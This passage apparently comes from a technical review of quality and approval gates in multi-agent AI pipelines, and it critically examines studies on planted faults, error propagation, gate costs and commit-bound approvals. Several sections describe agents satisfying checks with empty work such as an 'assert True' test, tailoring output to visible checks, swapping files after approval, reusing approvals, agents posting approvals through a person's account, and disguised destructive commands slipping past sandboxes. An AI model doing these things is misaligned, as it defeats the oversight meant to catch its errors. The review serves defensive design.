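| No gates | 64% |
| No retries | 58% |

Removing the gates lowered the score by 16 percentage points, or eight rules. The same five tests were used as gates and for scoring, so the experiment shows that agents pass a test more often when they can see the result and try again. It doesn't measure how many more labels an expert would approve. The scores are also noisy. Removing the gates and removing the retries should both leave the agent with roughly its first attempt, yet the two versions differ by six points.

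A gate can also sit between versions of an agent. In *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), a separate system repeatedly revises an agent's prompts, code and tools. The gate runs each revision on a fixed set of tasks and compares the results with the previous version's, task by task. In a test of tool use, it rejected a revision that fixed 42 tasks but broke 28, even though the agent passed more tasks overall. It accepted the next revision, which fixed 25 and broke 3.

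Zhang's ablation used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The gate made development steadier on the tasks it checked. With the gate, 3.1% of previously working tasks broke and there were no bad releases; without it, 14.8% broke and there were four. Zhang defined a bad release as one whose regressions exceeded a preset threshold, and counted regressions on the same tasks that the gate used. A gate that refuses revisions for breaking those tasks is almost certain to score well on that measure. There was no sign that the gate produced a better final agent. On tasks held back until the end, the agent developed with the gate succeeded 34.2% of the time and the one developed without it 35.0%.

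Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a release gate over 38 runs in four weeks. The product was a marketing assistant built from eight agents. For each run, software put up to 133 test questions to the assistant and calculated five measures, each with its own threshold:

- at least 80% of tasks completed without a fault
- at least 90% of research conversations with their context intact
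- a 95th-percentile response time under 15 seconds
- at least 95% of safety tests passed
- at least 80% of answers that needed evidence citing some

The gate passed builds that met every threshold, held those that narrowly missed one for a person to examine, and rejected any that scored below 70% of a target. It passed 36 builds and rejected the first two in the series because only half of their answers that needed evidence cited any. Without the evidence measure, both would have passed.

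Maiorano calls those two builds severe regressions, but the classification appears to come from the gate's own threshold, not from harm observed separately. There were only two rejections, both for the same reason, so the study provides little evidence about the other four measures. One of them, context, was 100% in every run. The evidence measure looks for a citation or a source identifier, and Maiorano notes that an answer could satisfy it without real support. The study provides better evidence about running time. The median run took just under seven minutes, and each additional question added about six seconds.

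The result of an ablation also depends on what happens to the work the missing gate would have handled. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a multi-stage security filter in which a late stage judges the cases that earlier stages find doubtful. Switching that stage off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". They recommend a second test that leaves the stage in place but fixes its verdict. In a pipeline, this means replacing the gate with one that always returns "pass" and keeping everything else, including routing and retries, the same.

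### Why weak gates report fewer breakages

These studies would all be easier to interpret if they gave the gates' detection rates. Estimating a detection rate requires artefacts with known defects, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the defects. In *SWE-Prometheus*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on ten models to improve the tests, documentation, dependencies and general upkeep of 60 real software repositories without changing what the software does. Each repository's gate was a set of tests that passed on the original code and had to pass again after the agent's changes. The researchers also planted faults in the code to see which gates would detect them.

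The share of agent runs in which the gate reported broken behaviour was as follows.

| Gate's response to planted faults | Repositories | Reported breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Detected them | 24 | 13% |
| Missed them ("blind") | 27 | 8% |
| Rated "vacuous" | 3 | 0% |

Six more repositories had no gate. The agents had no obvious reason to work more carefully in repositories with poor tests, so the poor tests most likely missed some of the damage. However, the groups contain different repositories, which may differ in how easily they break, and the 0% comes from only three repositories. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as consistent with missed regressions, and they recommend publishing breakage rates with the strength of the gate.

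A low rejection rate in a pipeline's log is ambiguous for the same reason. If 20% of artefacts are defective (p = 0.2) and the gate wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones (f = 0.05), a gate that detects 75% of defects rejects 19 artefacts in 100. A gate that detects only 25% rejects 9, which could look like an improvement in the agents' work, but 16% of the artefacts it passes are defective, compared with 6% for the first gate.

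### Work that satisfies only the gate

A gate that was once strong can change in the same way if the producing agent learns to meet the condition without meeting the requirement behind it. The gate's code stays the same, but its detection rate falls because a growing share of the remaining defects are ones it cannot detect. This can happen through training or through a retry loop within a single job. An error message that identifies exactly which condition failed helps the agent repair the work, but it also shows the agent the least it needs to change.

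Wu and colleagues give an example in which the work came from a fixed template rather than an agent. The template adds the same files to any repository without reading it. In one project, it added an automatic workflow to run the tests and a style checker, along with a single test containing only `assert True`, which can never fail. The evaluation collected this test and recorded a pass, while the style checker still reported 117 errors. Across ten repositories, the template averaged an improvement score of 0.272, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a perfect result, and it outscored two of the ten models. It gained nothing on reproducible installation or dependency security, where the evidence comes from running the project or analysing its dependencies.

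Adding more conditions of the same type would not help much here, since a template can add more files to meet them. A condition is harder to meet with empty work when it requires an outcome. In the rate-limit example, a gate that only checks whether the change includes a test would accept `assert True`. A gate that requires the tests to fail when the limiter is switched off would reject it, because `assert True` passes whether or not the limiter works. A more general version of this check plants a fault and requires the new tests to catch it.

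Engineers can also keep some checks out of the retry loop, so that the agent never receives their error messages, and compare the pass rates on these hidden checks and the visible ones. If work that passes the visible checks increasingly fails the hidden ones, the agent is tailoring its work to the visible checks. This comparison works only if the agent can't read or edit the hidden checks.

### Independence of model reviewers

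A reviewer that continues the producing agent's session has that agent's reasoning in its context, including the assumptions that led to any mistake. A fresh session removes that reasoning, but a reviewer using the same model still shares the agent's training, and a fresh session doesn't help if the handoff record repeats the same assumptions. The reviewer's independence therefore depends separately on its session, its model and the material it receives.

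Zhang's experiment bears on the third. In the standard design, a critic model reads the grading rules and the record of what the agent did, then describes what went wrong without seeing the agent's prompts or code. When Zhang let the critic see them, regressions rose from 3.1% to 6.7%. The revised agents passed more of the development tasks (83.5% against 78.5%) but fewer of the held-back ones (32.5% against 34.2%). One would expect this pattern if the revisions had begun to fit the evaluation, but the difference on the held-back tasks is small and comes from one benchmark.

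This comparison supports UT Austin's advice to withhold the builder's account from the reviewer, though the reviewer still needs the original request. The critic was a separate component in both versions, so this is not a direct comparison of a fresh session with a continued one.

### False rejections and the cost of a judge

A model judge's false-rejection rate is hard to measure because someone has to decide which rejections were wrong. Maiorano drew 60 answers from the marketing assistant's test runs, 20 that had failed the automated checks and 40 that had passed. Two people and a judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) then assessed the answers without seeing the earlier verdicts.

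The judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the automated checks had passed, a false-rejection rate of 22.5% if those checks are the standard. But its reasons included truncated answers, invented product features and replies in the wrong language, so many of the nine probably had real faults that the checks had missed. The judge also accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the checks had failed. Nine of those had failed only because they were too slow, and four because the request had taken the wrong path through the agents. Neither problem was visible in the text that the judge read.

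Human judgment was also an imperfect standard. The two evaluators agreed on 83% of the answers, and the judge agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 73%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36 between the two people. The judge also belonged to the same model family as the assistant, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have missed some of the same things the assistant missed.

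Melamed and colleagues adjust their judges to match an expert. For each quality that a judge will assess, the expert marks a sample of artefacts as valid or invalid and gives reasons. The judge then assesses part of the sample by a majority vote of three calls, and another model reads its disagreements with the expert and rewrites its instructions. Melamed and colleagues keep the instructions that, on a separate part of the sample, match the expert well and let through the fewest bad artefacts. They accept more false rejections to catch more bad artefacts, which makes sense when a retry uses few resources and a bad rule reaches every customer. However, the judge also copies one expert's standards, including any mistakes in them.

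In the labelling experiment, the judges raised the pass rate by 12 points but probably also accounted for much of the token use. The complete version used about 133,000 tokens per artefact, roughly two and a half times as many as the reduced versions, so the version without judges used around 53,000. Over 50 rules, the complete version uses about 4 million more tokens and produces six more passing labels, or nearly 700,000 tokens for each extra pass. The extra tokens probably come from both the judges' own calls and the revisions they prompted. The programmed tests run first, which saves tokens because an artefact with a syntax error never reaches a judge.

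## Where to place gates and when they pay

Every gate uses tokens or time, so a designer has to choose which handoffs to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared three arrangements of the same pipeline. With no gate, 60.7% of planted errors reached the final report. A check at the end barely reduced that (58.4%), while gates at every handoff cut it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any. The results favour early checking, but the experiment's design exaggerates the advantage.

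### One wrong figure in four documents

The pipeline writes financial reports from company filings. A researcher agent extracts figures, an analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, and a writer turns the analysis into a short narrative. A reviewer then checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text.

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which the researcher gives as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion.

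| Agent | What its text contains | What a checker needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs of $71.2 billion | The figure in the filing |
| Analyst | A rise of 8.3% on the previous year | Both years' figures and the calculation |
| Writer | "Significant cost headwinds", with supply-chain disruption as the cause | The same, plus evidence for the cause |
| Reviewer | Approval of the analysis as sound | All of the above |

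The 8.3% rise implies that Boeing's costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If that figure was right, costs had fallen by about 4%, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. Correcting only the $71.2 billion at the end would leave the growth rate and the explanation in place, so the analyst and the writer both have to revise their work.

### The three-way comparison

The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of questions and answers about company filings. Software planted two or three errors in the researcher's output for each of 140 questions, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

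The gate was an ordinary program that compared the numbers in an agent's text with reference values. When it found a wrong number, it attached a correction and passed the text on, so it was weaker than a gate that stops a handoff until the error is fixed.

| Measure | No gate | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
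| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to unfinished corrections. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not insert the right one, leaving a gap in the report. The model that scored quality also had no access to the correct figures, so it could give a high score to a fluent report that relied on a false number.

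They rule out false rejections as the cause because only 1 of the 266 interventions was mistaken. But 266 is also the number of planted errors the gates caught. The audit therefore seems to cover only flags on numbers already known to be wrong, so it provides little evidence of how often the gates rejected correct ones.

The quality difference may also be partly noise. The end check ran after the last agent and could not change the report, so the first two columns should differ only by chance. Yet their quality scores differ by 0.28, more than the 0.23 difference between the gated pipeline and the one with no gate. Their 2.3-point difference in surviving errors must also be due to chance.

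Survival is a narrow measure. An error appears to count as surviving only if the text still contains a number within 2% of the planted one. A report that dropped the $71.2 billion figure but kept the 8.3% rise would then count as free of that error.

### Timing and the power to correct

The handoff gates ran earlier than the end check and, unlike it, could pass a correction to another agent. A fair test of timing would let the end check send a faulty report back for repair. Singh and Pawar did not run that test, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the result. They ran the pipeline on gpt-4o-mini without gates and tested each agent's output with two detectors, a number-matching program with reference values and GPT-4o without references.

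| Output tested | Number matcher | GPT-4o without references |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 91.9% | 72.0% |
| Analyst | 73.1% | 60.4% |
| Writer | 65.0% | 53.2% |
| Reviewer | 67.1% | 50.9% |

Both detectors found fewer errors later in the pipeline, so timing matters, but the matcher still found 67.1% of the errors at the end. If an end gate could return those errors and the agents repaired them all, at most about 33% would remain, compared with 58.4% for the check that could only report them. On that estimate, being able to return errors for repair explains more than half of the gap between the end check and the handoff gates. The estimate favors the end gate because it assumes perfect repair, and it combines results from two models.

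Detection rates fall partly because errors become harder to recognise as agents rework them, and partly because some errors drop out of the text. In the ungated Gemini pipeline, the planted number was present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer. Some of the 23.7% of errors that neither detector found in the final reports may therefore have been absent from those reports.

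Planting every error in the researcher's output also favoured the first gate, which could check all of them in their original form. An arithmetic mistake by the analyst would arise only after that gate had run, as would the implementation errors that dominated in *SpecFirst*. Singh and Pawar's advice to invest in the first handoff is sound for errors that start there, but one needs a pipeline's own failure records to tell how many do.

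### What the gates knew

A gate that already has the right answers will do better than one that has to find them. In the detection experiment, the number matcher had the FinanceBench answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's output from before the errors went in, which is effectively an answer key. Singh and Pawar do not separately list the references for the three-way comparison, but those gates attached corrections, so they must have had a source of correct values.

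A working pipeline would have only the filing and no answer key, so its gate would need to find the right table, line and year before comparing anything, and it could make the same mistake as the researcher. The fall to 16.2% is therefore best read as an upper bound on what these gates would achieve in such a pipeline. A better number parser could improve on it, because the program missed some errors when an agent changed "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B", rounded a figure or converted its units.

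Singh and Pawar also asked models to find the errors in the researcher's output without references. Detection ranged from 51.4% with Llama-3-70B to 87.0% with Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 75.4% for the first gate, which had references. These figures count only detections, so a model that flagged every number would score 100%. The models found wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, since a large company's costs can be wrong by 15% and still look plausible.

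The agents ran on old models, gpt-4o-mini from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. A newer model would probably apply an attached correction more reliably, which would make the gates more effective. It might also make fewer extraction errors, leaving fewer for the gates to catch. The ranking of the results is more likely to carry over to newer models than the percentages are.

### Why the escape rates do not multiply

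Singh and Pawar predict survival by multiplying the share of errors that each gate missed:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

They compare this prediction with the 16.2% of errors left in the final reports and attribute the gap to reformatted numbers. The share of errors that passed all three gates tests the formula directly, and it was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction.

| Planted errors | If misses were independent | Observed |
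|---|---|---|
| Total | 346 | 346 |
| Missed by gate 1 | 85 | 85 |
| Missed by gate 1, caught by gate 2 or 3 | 48 | 5 |
| Missed by all three | 37 | 80 |

The later gates caught only about 6% of the errors that the first one missed. The formula should use the share of gate 1's misses that gate 2 also misses, but 0.483 is gate 2's miss rate across all 346 errors, most of which gate 1 had caught. Gate 2 caught about 179 errors, at least 174 of which gate 1 had already caught.

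The gates tend to miss the same errors because they run the same program. If the program cannot read a number in a certain format at the first handoff, it will usually fail again at the second. Suppose a quarter of the errors are in a form the program cannot read, and it catches all the others. Each gate then has an escape rate of 25%. Multiplying the rates for three gates gives 1.6%, but together the gates still let through 25% of the errors.

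The third gate's escape rate of 89.3% is misleading for another reason. It is also calculated from all 346 errors, although the planted number was still in the text in only 24.6% of cases when the writer finished. If the gate can flag only numbers in the text, it caught about 43% of those it could have caught. The 89.3% therefore does not show that an error becomes nearly impossible to find once it is part of a narrative.

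Catching the same error twice may still have been useful. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet the wrong number was still present in 70.2% of cases after the analyst, so the analyst often ignored the correction. After the second gate and the writer, the wrong number remained in 24.6% of cases, compared with 65.9% in the ungated pipeline. The second gate may have repeated a warning that the analyst had ignored, or the writer may have acted on the first gate's correction. No run used the first gate alone, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

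If the goal is to make agents apply corrections, strengthening the first gate would work better than adding a second. The first gate could replace the wrong number itself or refuse the handoff until the number is gone. A second gate needs a different method to catch errors that the first one missed. In the Boeing example, it could recalculate the growth rate from the two years' filings instead of looking for the same number again.

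### A rule for adding a gate

A gate is worth running if the losses it prevents exceed the combined cost of running it and rejecting sound artefacts. As before, p is the share of artefacts that are defective, d the detection rate and f the false-rejection rate. Let c be the cost of one run, R the cost of a false rejection, and L the loss avoided by catching an error at the gate.

For each artefact, the gate catches a defect with probability p·d and saves L. It refuses a sound artefact with probability (1 − p)·f and costs R. It costs c every time. It is worth adding when

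p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

L is the expected cost of letting the error continue minus the cost of correcting it now, so it has to allow for later checks. In the rate-limit example, suppose a wrong specification costs $200 in support and repairs if it reaches the customer. Later agents catch one error in five, which costs $10 in rework, and correcting the specification immediately costs $1. Then L = 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $161.

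Suppose that 5% of specifications are wrong, and that a gate comparing them with the customer's request catches 75% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones. Each run of the gate costs $0.10 and each false rejection costs $2. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.75 × $161 = $6.04 per specification, and the expected cost is $0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $2 = $0.20. The table varies these numbers.

| Gate | p | d | L | Saving | Cost | Pays? |
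|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 5% | 75% | $161 | $6.04 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Same gate, harmless errors | 5% | 75% | $2 | $0.08 | $0.20 | No |
| Same gate, f = 25% and R = $20 | 5% | 75% | $161 | $6.04 | $4.85 | Narrowly |
| Second gate, independent misses | 1.4% | 75% | $161 | $1.65 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Second gate, overlapping misses | 1.4% | 6% | $161 | $0.13 | $0.20 | No |

The first gate would still be worth running if only one specification in 600 were wrong, because the loss is far larger than the cost of a check. The last two rows use the defect rate that remains after the first gate. They differ only in the share of remaining errors that the second gate can catch, which was 6% in the financial pipeline. An engineer who instead used the second gate's overall detection rate of 75% would overestimate its value more than twelvefold.

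The rule also qualifies a recommendation from Singh and Pawar, who call the last gate economically unjustified where resources are tight. Their three gates make no model calls and add about 0.9 seconds per report. Over 140 reports, two gates therefore add about 84 seconds and catch five errors that the first gate missed. That is worthwhile if a wrong figure in a financial report does any real harm and the gates rarely refuse sound figures. A model judge that reads the whole report would have a much higher c, and the same five errors might not justify it.

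When a gate moves later in the pipeline, detection tends to fall as agents alter the error, and L falls because more of the rework is already unavoidable. But p rises because more agents have had a chance to make mistakes. The best place is often just before a step that is expensive, hard to reverse or shared by many agents. Singh and Pawar recommend gates where parallel branches meet and before an agent writes to permanent memory. They tested neither, but the rule supports the memory gate because L is large when a false entry can mislead every agent that later reads it.

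When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into an input that all agents received, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This suggests that a check on the shared input could prevent a much larger loss of accuracy than a check on one agent's private input.

However, the first agents are not always the best place to intervene. Yu and colleagues also compared supplying retrieved evidence to the entry agents, to every agent, or to one agent that their propagation model selected. Supplying only the selected agent gave higher accuracy than supplying the entry agents on all three models and used fewer tokens. Compared with supplying every agent, it used 55–60% of the tokens, and accuracy was 4 points higher on one model, 2 points lower on another, and more than 2 points lower on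 the third. These tests placed evidence rather than gates, but they suggest measuring where errors spread before choosing where to intervene.

### A gate that comes too late

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline that takes a machine-learning research idea through experiments to a finished paper. Software saves every value from the experiments to a registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent drafts the paper, a program looks up each number in the registry. It rejects the draft if a number in the abstract, experiments or results section is missing from the registry.

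The gate prevents a serious failure, in which papers report values that no experiment recorded. In a test on ten topics, with the best of three attempts kept for each, the complete system produced three acceptable papers, all free of invented values. Without the gate it produced five, but only two were free of them. Removing the gate lowered the average quality score only slightly, from 5.62 to 5.48, so a designer who looked just at scores and acceptances might have left it out.

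In a separate set of 70 runs, 13 produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at stage 17, where drafting begins. That stage has the first strict check against invented results, which blocks drafting when a run has no usable measurements. The problems began in earlier stages, where some runs lacked a software package or could not load a dataset, and others planned more experiments than their time budget allowed.

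Stopping these runs was correct, but a check before the experiments could have found a missing package with almost no work. By stage 17, the system had already produced an analysis and an outline that it could not use. Liu and colleagues suggest letting the draft continue, with the upstream cause stated in its header and limitations. That would help with diagnosis but would not recover the wasted work.

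An early check also needs to be able to stop the run. On one topic, the system compared eight methods of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. The measured bias was exactly zero for all eight. A checker issued a warning about the identical results, but the run continued and produced a paper that could not answer its research question. The number gate passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements.

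The same 70 runs give some evidence on early and late intervention. Liu and colleagues used scripted guidance in place of a person at selected stages and scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10. The mean score was 4.03 with no guidance, 4.28 with guidance at three stages before the experiments, 5.08 with guidance at three stages after them, and 7.27 with guidance at all six. Early guidance made the experiments feasible, while late guidance kept the papers from claiming more than the results supported but could not supply missing evidence.

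Intervening at all 23 stages averaged only 5.19, but most of those interventions were approvals with no guidance. The comparison therefore varies the content of the guidance as well as its position. Each average excludes runs that produced no valid paper, so it covers six to ten topics. The comparison is better evidence for placing checks in both halves of the pipeline than for any particular number of checks.

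### Fewer handoffs

A designer can also remove a handoff instead of putting a gate there. If one agent both interprets the customer's request and writes the rate limiter, it can see the words "per minute" while it writes the code. However, there may then be no separate specification to check, and no way to give planning and coding different write scopes.

Ray (2026), in *Agent Capsules*, describes software that decides automatically when to merge agents. Its purpose is to save tokens, since every separate model call repeats instructions and context. It starts with one call per agent and calculates a score for each group of agents. For groups of two or more, the score is

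s = 0.45r + 0.25 min(n/4, 1) + 0.25 min(t/3, 1) − 0.05 min(h/(n − 1), 1)

Here r is the ratio of coordination tokens to output tokens, n the number of agents, t the average number of tool calls per agent, and h the length of the dependency chain. Under the default settings, a group becomes a candidate for merging when its score stays at or above 0.23. A judge model then scores a trial of the merged version, and the software blocks the merge if that score is below a quality floor, which was 0.75 in the experiments.

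After a merge, the software keeps a running average of the judge's scores, by default over the last ten runs. If the average falls below the floor, the group returns to separate calls or moves to the next of these modes:

1. **Standard:** one call does the work of every agent in the group.
2. **Two-phase:** each agent uses its tools separately, and one call then does all the reasoning.
3. **Sequential:** each agent has its own call and receives earlier agents' output, so nothing is actually merged.

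This gate controls the average quality of a configuration. It does not inspect each artefact before a handoff, so one bad report can pass while the average stays above the floor. A pipeline that needs every report to be right would still need ordinary gates that check each one.

The clearest token saving came from merging agents in a 14-agent pipeline that used Claude Haiku to write briefings on competing companies. Total tokens fell by 29%, from 11,259 to 7,997 per run, and the quality score went from 0.827 to 0.815. The judge cannot reliably detect differences below 0.03, so quality may not have dropped at all. But each merged call combined three agents that used no tools and never passed work to one another, so merging them did not shorten a chain of handoffs.

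Merging did worse when agents used tools or had to reason at length. On a code-review task with Claude Sonnet, quality was 0.313 when the software could use only the standard merge, because the agents reviewed code they had not read. Quality rose to 0.724 when the software could switch to the other modes. On a five-agent investigation of a company, Haiku stopped using its tools in merged calls and its quality stayed below the floor in every mode, so the gate allowed no saving.

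Haiku also had the highest merging score of the models tested, largely because it made many tool calls when its agents worked separately. This suggests that the score mainly identifies where merging might save tokens, although Ray presents it as a prediction of when merging is safe. The quality gate has to determine whether merging is safe. The automatic system does not always save tokens either. On the company investigation with Sonnet, it used 25% more tokens than making one call per agent, though its quality score was higher (0.680 against 0.633).

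Ray planted no errors, so these results don't show whether fewer handoffs stop mistakes from spreading. They suggest that independent jobs that use no tools are the easiest to combine, and that a designer should retest quality after every merge.

Liu and colleagues tried coarser and finer divisions before settling on 23 stages. In an early version with 12 stages, a single model call might search the literature, select papers and extract their findings. The intermediate work was poor, and later stages built on it. Versions with more than 30 stages spent too much effort reconstructing the context each new call needed. Liu and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison, so 23 came from trial and error in one system and is not a target for others. In the final version, every stage has required input and output fields and its own acceptance criteria, such as producing at least two hypotheses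 that an experiment could prove false.

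## Gates that need a person's approval

Some handoffs need a person's approval because they depend on what the customer wants or who will answer for the result, which an automated gate can't determine. In the rate-limit example, the customer would see at once that "100 requests per second" is wrong. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at MewDesign, a company with an AI design product, where people approve each plan and each release to the test environment or to customers. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes the same kind of gate for claims in scientific papers.

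| Transition | The person's question | Why a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| From plan to coding | Is this what we want? | The person knows the intention, and all later work builds on the plan. |
| From code to the test environment | May this version run on a shared system? | The change now has effects outside the agent's own workspace. |
| From testing to customers | Are the possible consequences acceptable? | Customers may suffer harm that nobody can undo. |
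| From result to published claim | Does the evidence support this statement? | The authors are responsible for it, whatever a reviewing model concludes. |

A person's time raises the cost c in the rule for adding a gate, so approval is worth requiring mainly where an error would do a lot of damage. With the earlier figures, checking the specification saves $6.04 on average, so the check would be worth it if it took $5 of someone's time, but not if it took $10. MewDesign bars its agents from some actions entirely, including database migrations and changes to payment logic.

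### While the pipeline waits

A gate needs a rule for when nobody answers. If silence counted as consent, the gate would be weakest at night and on holidays, when nobody is there to step in. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) denies any request that goes unanswered for a fixed time. It doesn't attribute the denial to anyone, so a later reader of the log won't think that somebody considered the action and rejected it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that also rejects requests by default when no person is present, although its user can set it to approve them instead.

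A refusal should stop the action but not the job, so a blocker includes a fallback. At MewDesign, an agent that has to stop writes its reason to a shared record on GitHub, the service that hosts the company's code. A later run works from that record instead of an agent's memory, and it checks whether an earlier run already carried out the action. Without that check, a restarted agent could deploy the same release twice.

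Approval gates also need a rule for unclear answers. In one MewDesign job, the planning agent published its plan at 05:17. A reply at 05:59 contained the approval phrase and some additional text, so the software did not accept it, and the exact phrase arrived at 08:03. Requiring the exact phrase is reasonable because additional text can contain a condition, such as "if the limit is per minute", that an agent might overlook. But an immediate request for a clear answer might have saved most of the two hours between the replies. The job took nine hours, and nearly four of them were spent waiting for valid answers, including a later approval for the test release.

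### When the work changes after approval

Suppose the customer approves version 12 of the rate limiter, and the coder then makes one more correction. If the approval is recorded for the task rather than for version 12, the release agent will find it and release version 13, which nobody has approved. The same thing can happen with a pull request (a proposed code change), because its code can change while its name and comments stay the same.

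Pang and colleagues prevent this by making each approval name an exact version:

1. A planning agent publishes a numbered plan, and a person approves that number. The approval does not extend to the next version of the plan.
2. A building agent reads the approved plan and writes the code in a separate copy of the repository.
3. A reviewing agent checks the latest commit, which is a saved state of the repository with its own identifier, against the plan and the test results.
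4. A release agent places a lock on that commit, and a person approves the same commit for the test environment.
5. Before the merge, software checks that the approver is on a list of trusted people and that the approval covers this action, this piece of work and this environment. It also checks that the approval matches the current commit, has not expired and has not served for an earlier release.
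6. The release agent merges the code and marks the approval as used. It then checks the running service itself, because a deployment system can accept a request without installing the new version.

A new commit cancels the approval, the lock and the test evidence for the previous commit, so nobody has to judge whether the change was small enough to ignore.

Pang and colleagues audited 50 records the pipeline created over three days in July 2026. Five pull requests obtained a lock. Three reached the test environment, and two stopped before the merge. In one of the three, a review led to a new commit after the test release, and the old approval lapsed. The agents opened a replacement, but its tests had passed on a merge with an older version of the main code. The reviewing agent stopped instead of accepting those results.

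That is one episode in one company, audited by the system's primary designer. The audit did not compare the pipeline with one that lacked the version rule, and nobody introduced faults on purpose. It is evidence that the rule can work in production, but it does not estimate how many stale releases the rule prevents.

The design also has two gaps. A new commit can arrive in the moment between the check and the merge. More seriously, MewDesign's automation posts to GitHub through a person's account, so a comment's author name does not show whether a person or an agent wrote it. The check for a trusted approver therefore depends on the rule that keeps agents from writing approvals. At one startup, many merges relied on approvals that an agent had submitted, according to a study cited in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*.

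### Approving the exact bytes

Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to build instructions. A Makefile lists the commands that turn source code into a program, so an agent that can edit the Makefile can make the next build run almost anything. In L3M, approval works as follows:

1. An agent writes or edits the Makefile.
2. A person reads it and approves it with a command that no agent can use.
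3. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any byte changes, from the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. It stores the hash where no agent session can write.
4. Before each build, software compares the current files with the hash. It also accepts no arguments from the model, which could otherwise alter what an approved command does.
5. If any byte differs, the build does not run until a person approves again.

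A MewDesign approval is tied to a commit, which covers the whole repository, so correcting a spelling mistake in a help page cancels the approval. An L3M approval lapses only when the approved files change, which reduces repeated requests but leaves more outside the approval. For example, when a person approves a Makefile, the hash does not cover the source code that the build compiles, so that code can change without cancelling the approval.

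Support for L3M's approval step comes mainly from formal proofs. Eisenach and colleagues prove some properties of the software, including that an approved build takes no arguments from the model, but they did not test the approval step in their experiments.

Jing measured a similar mechanism. An early version checked only the agent's description of what it would do, so an agent could obtain approval and then swap the file. In an end-to-end test of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the file's bytes, none of the seven ran. In a larger set of 31 attacks on approvals, checking the bytes again just before execution raised the number blocked from 19 to 28. Making each approval work only once raised the share of blocked attempts to reuse an old approval from 77.8% to 100%.

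### Blocked harm and refused work

Jing's full design has four separate components. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate then allows it, denies it or asks a person. An executor rechecks the approval before carrying out an approved action, and an auditor regularly reviews the log for unresolved items. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so the same action always gets the same verdict, whichever model proposed it.

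The test set has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous actions, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual form
- 31 attacks on the approval itself
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, to see whether the system then refuses to act

The main results come from the legitimate tasks and from the 117 disguised actions that could actually run.

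| Version | Disguised harmful actions permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and a second check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which limits where a program can write, blocked another 27 harmful actions. It also caused all six refusals of legitimate work, because it blocked writes to some folders that the policy gate allowed. Making the two lists of allowed folders match might recover some of the lost work without weakening the policy gate.

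The sandbox row comes from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. That is close to the simulated rate, but the simulation had predicted none of those five, so it is a poor guide to which attacks succeed. Most of the five deleted files inside the permitted workspace, but one deleted a decoy on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented.

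No person took part in the test either. Jing counted every request for approval as granted, in both columns. The 7.7% is therefore the result when the approver says yes to everything, and a careful approver could only lower it. An absent approver would also lower it, but would probably raise the 11.1%, because any legitimate task that needed approval would be refused.

The same counting rule affects Jing's comparison with prompts, because a model that asked for approval, as instructed, counted as having permitted the action. Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 of the cases five times. By Jing's count, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, so its 100% does not mean that it always went ahead. The models' inconsistency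 is stronger evidence against relying on a prompt. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases.

### Asking about some actions only

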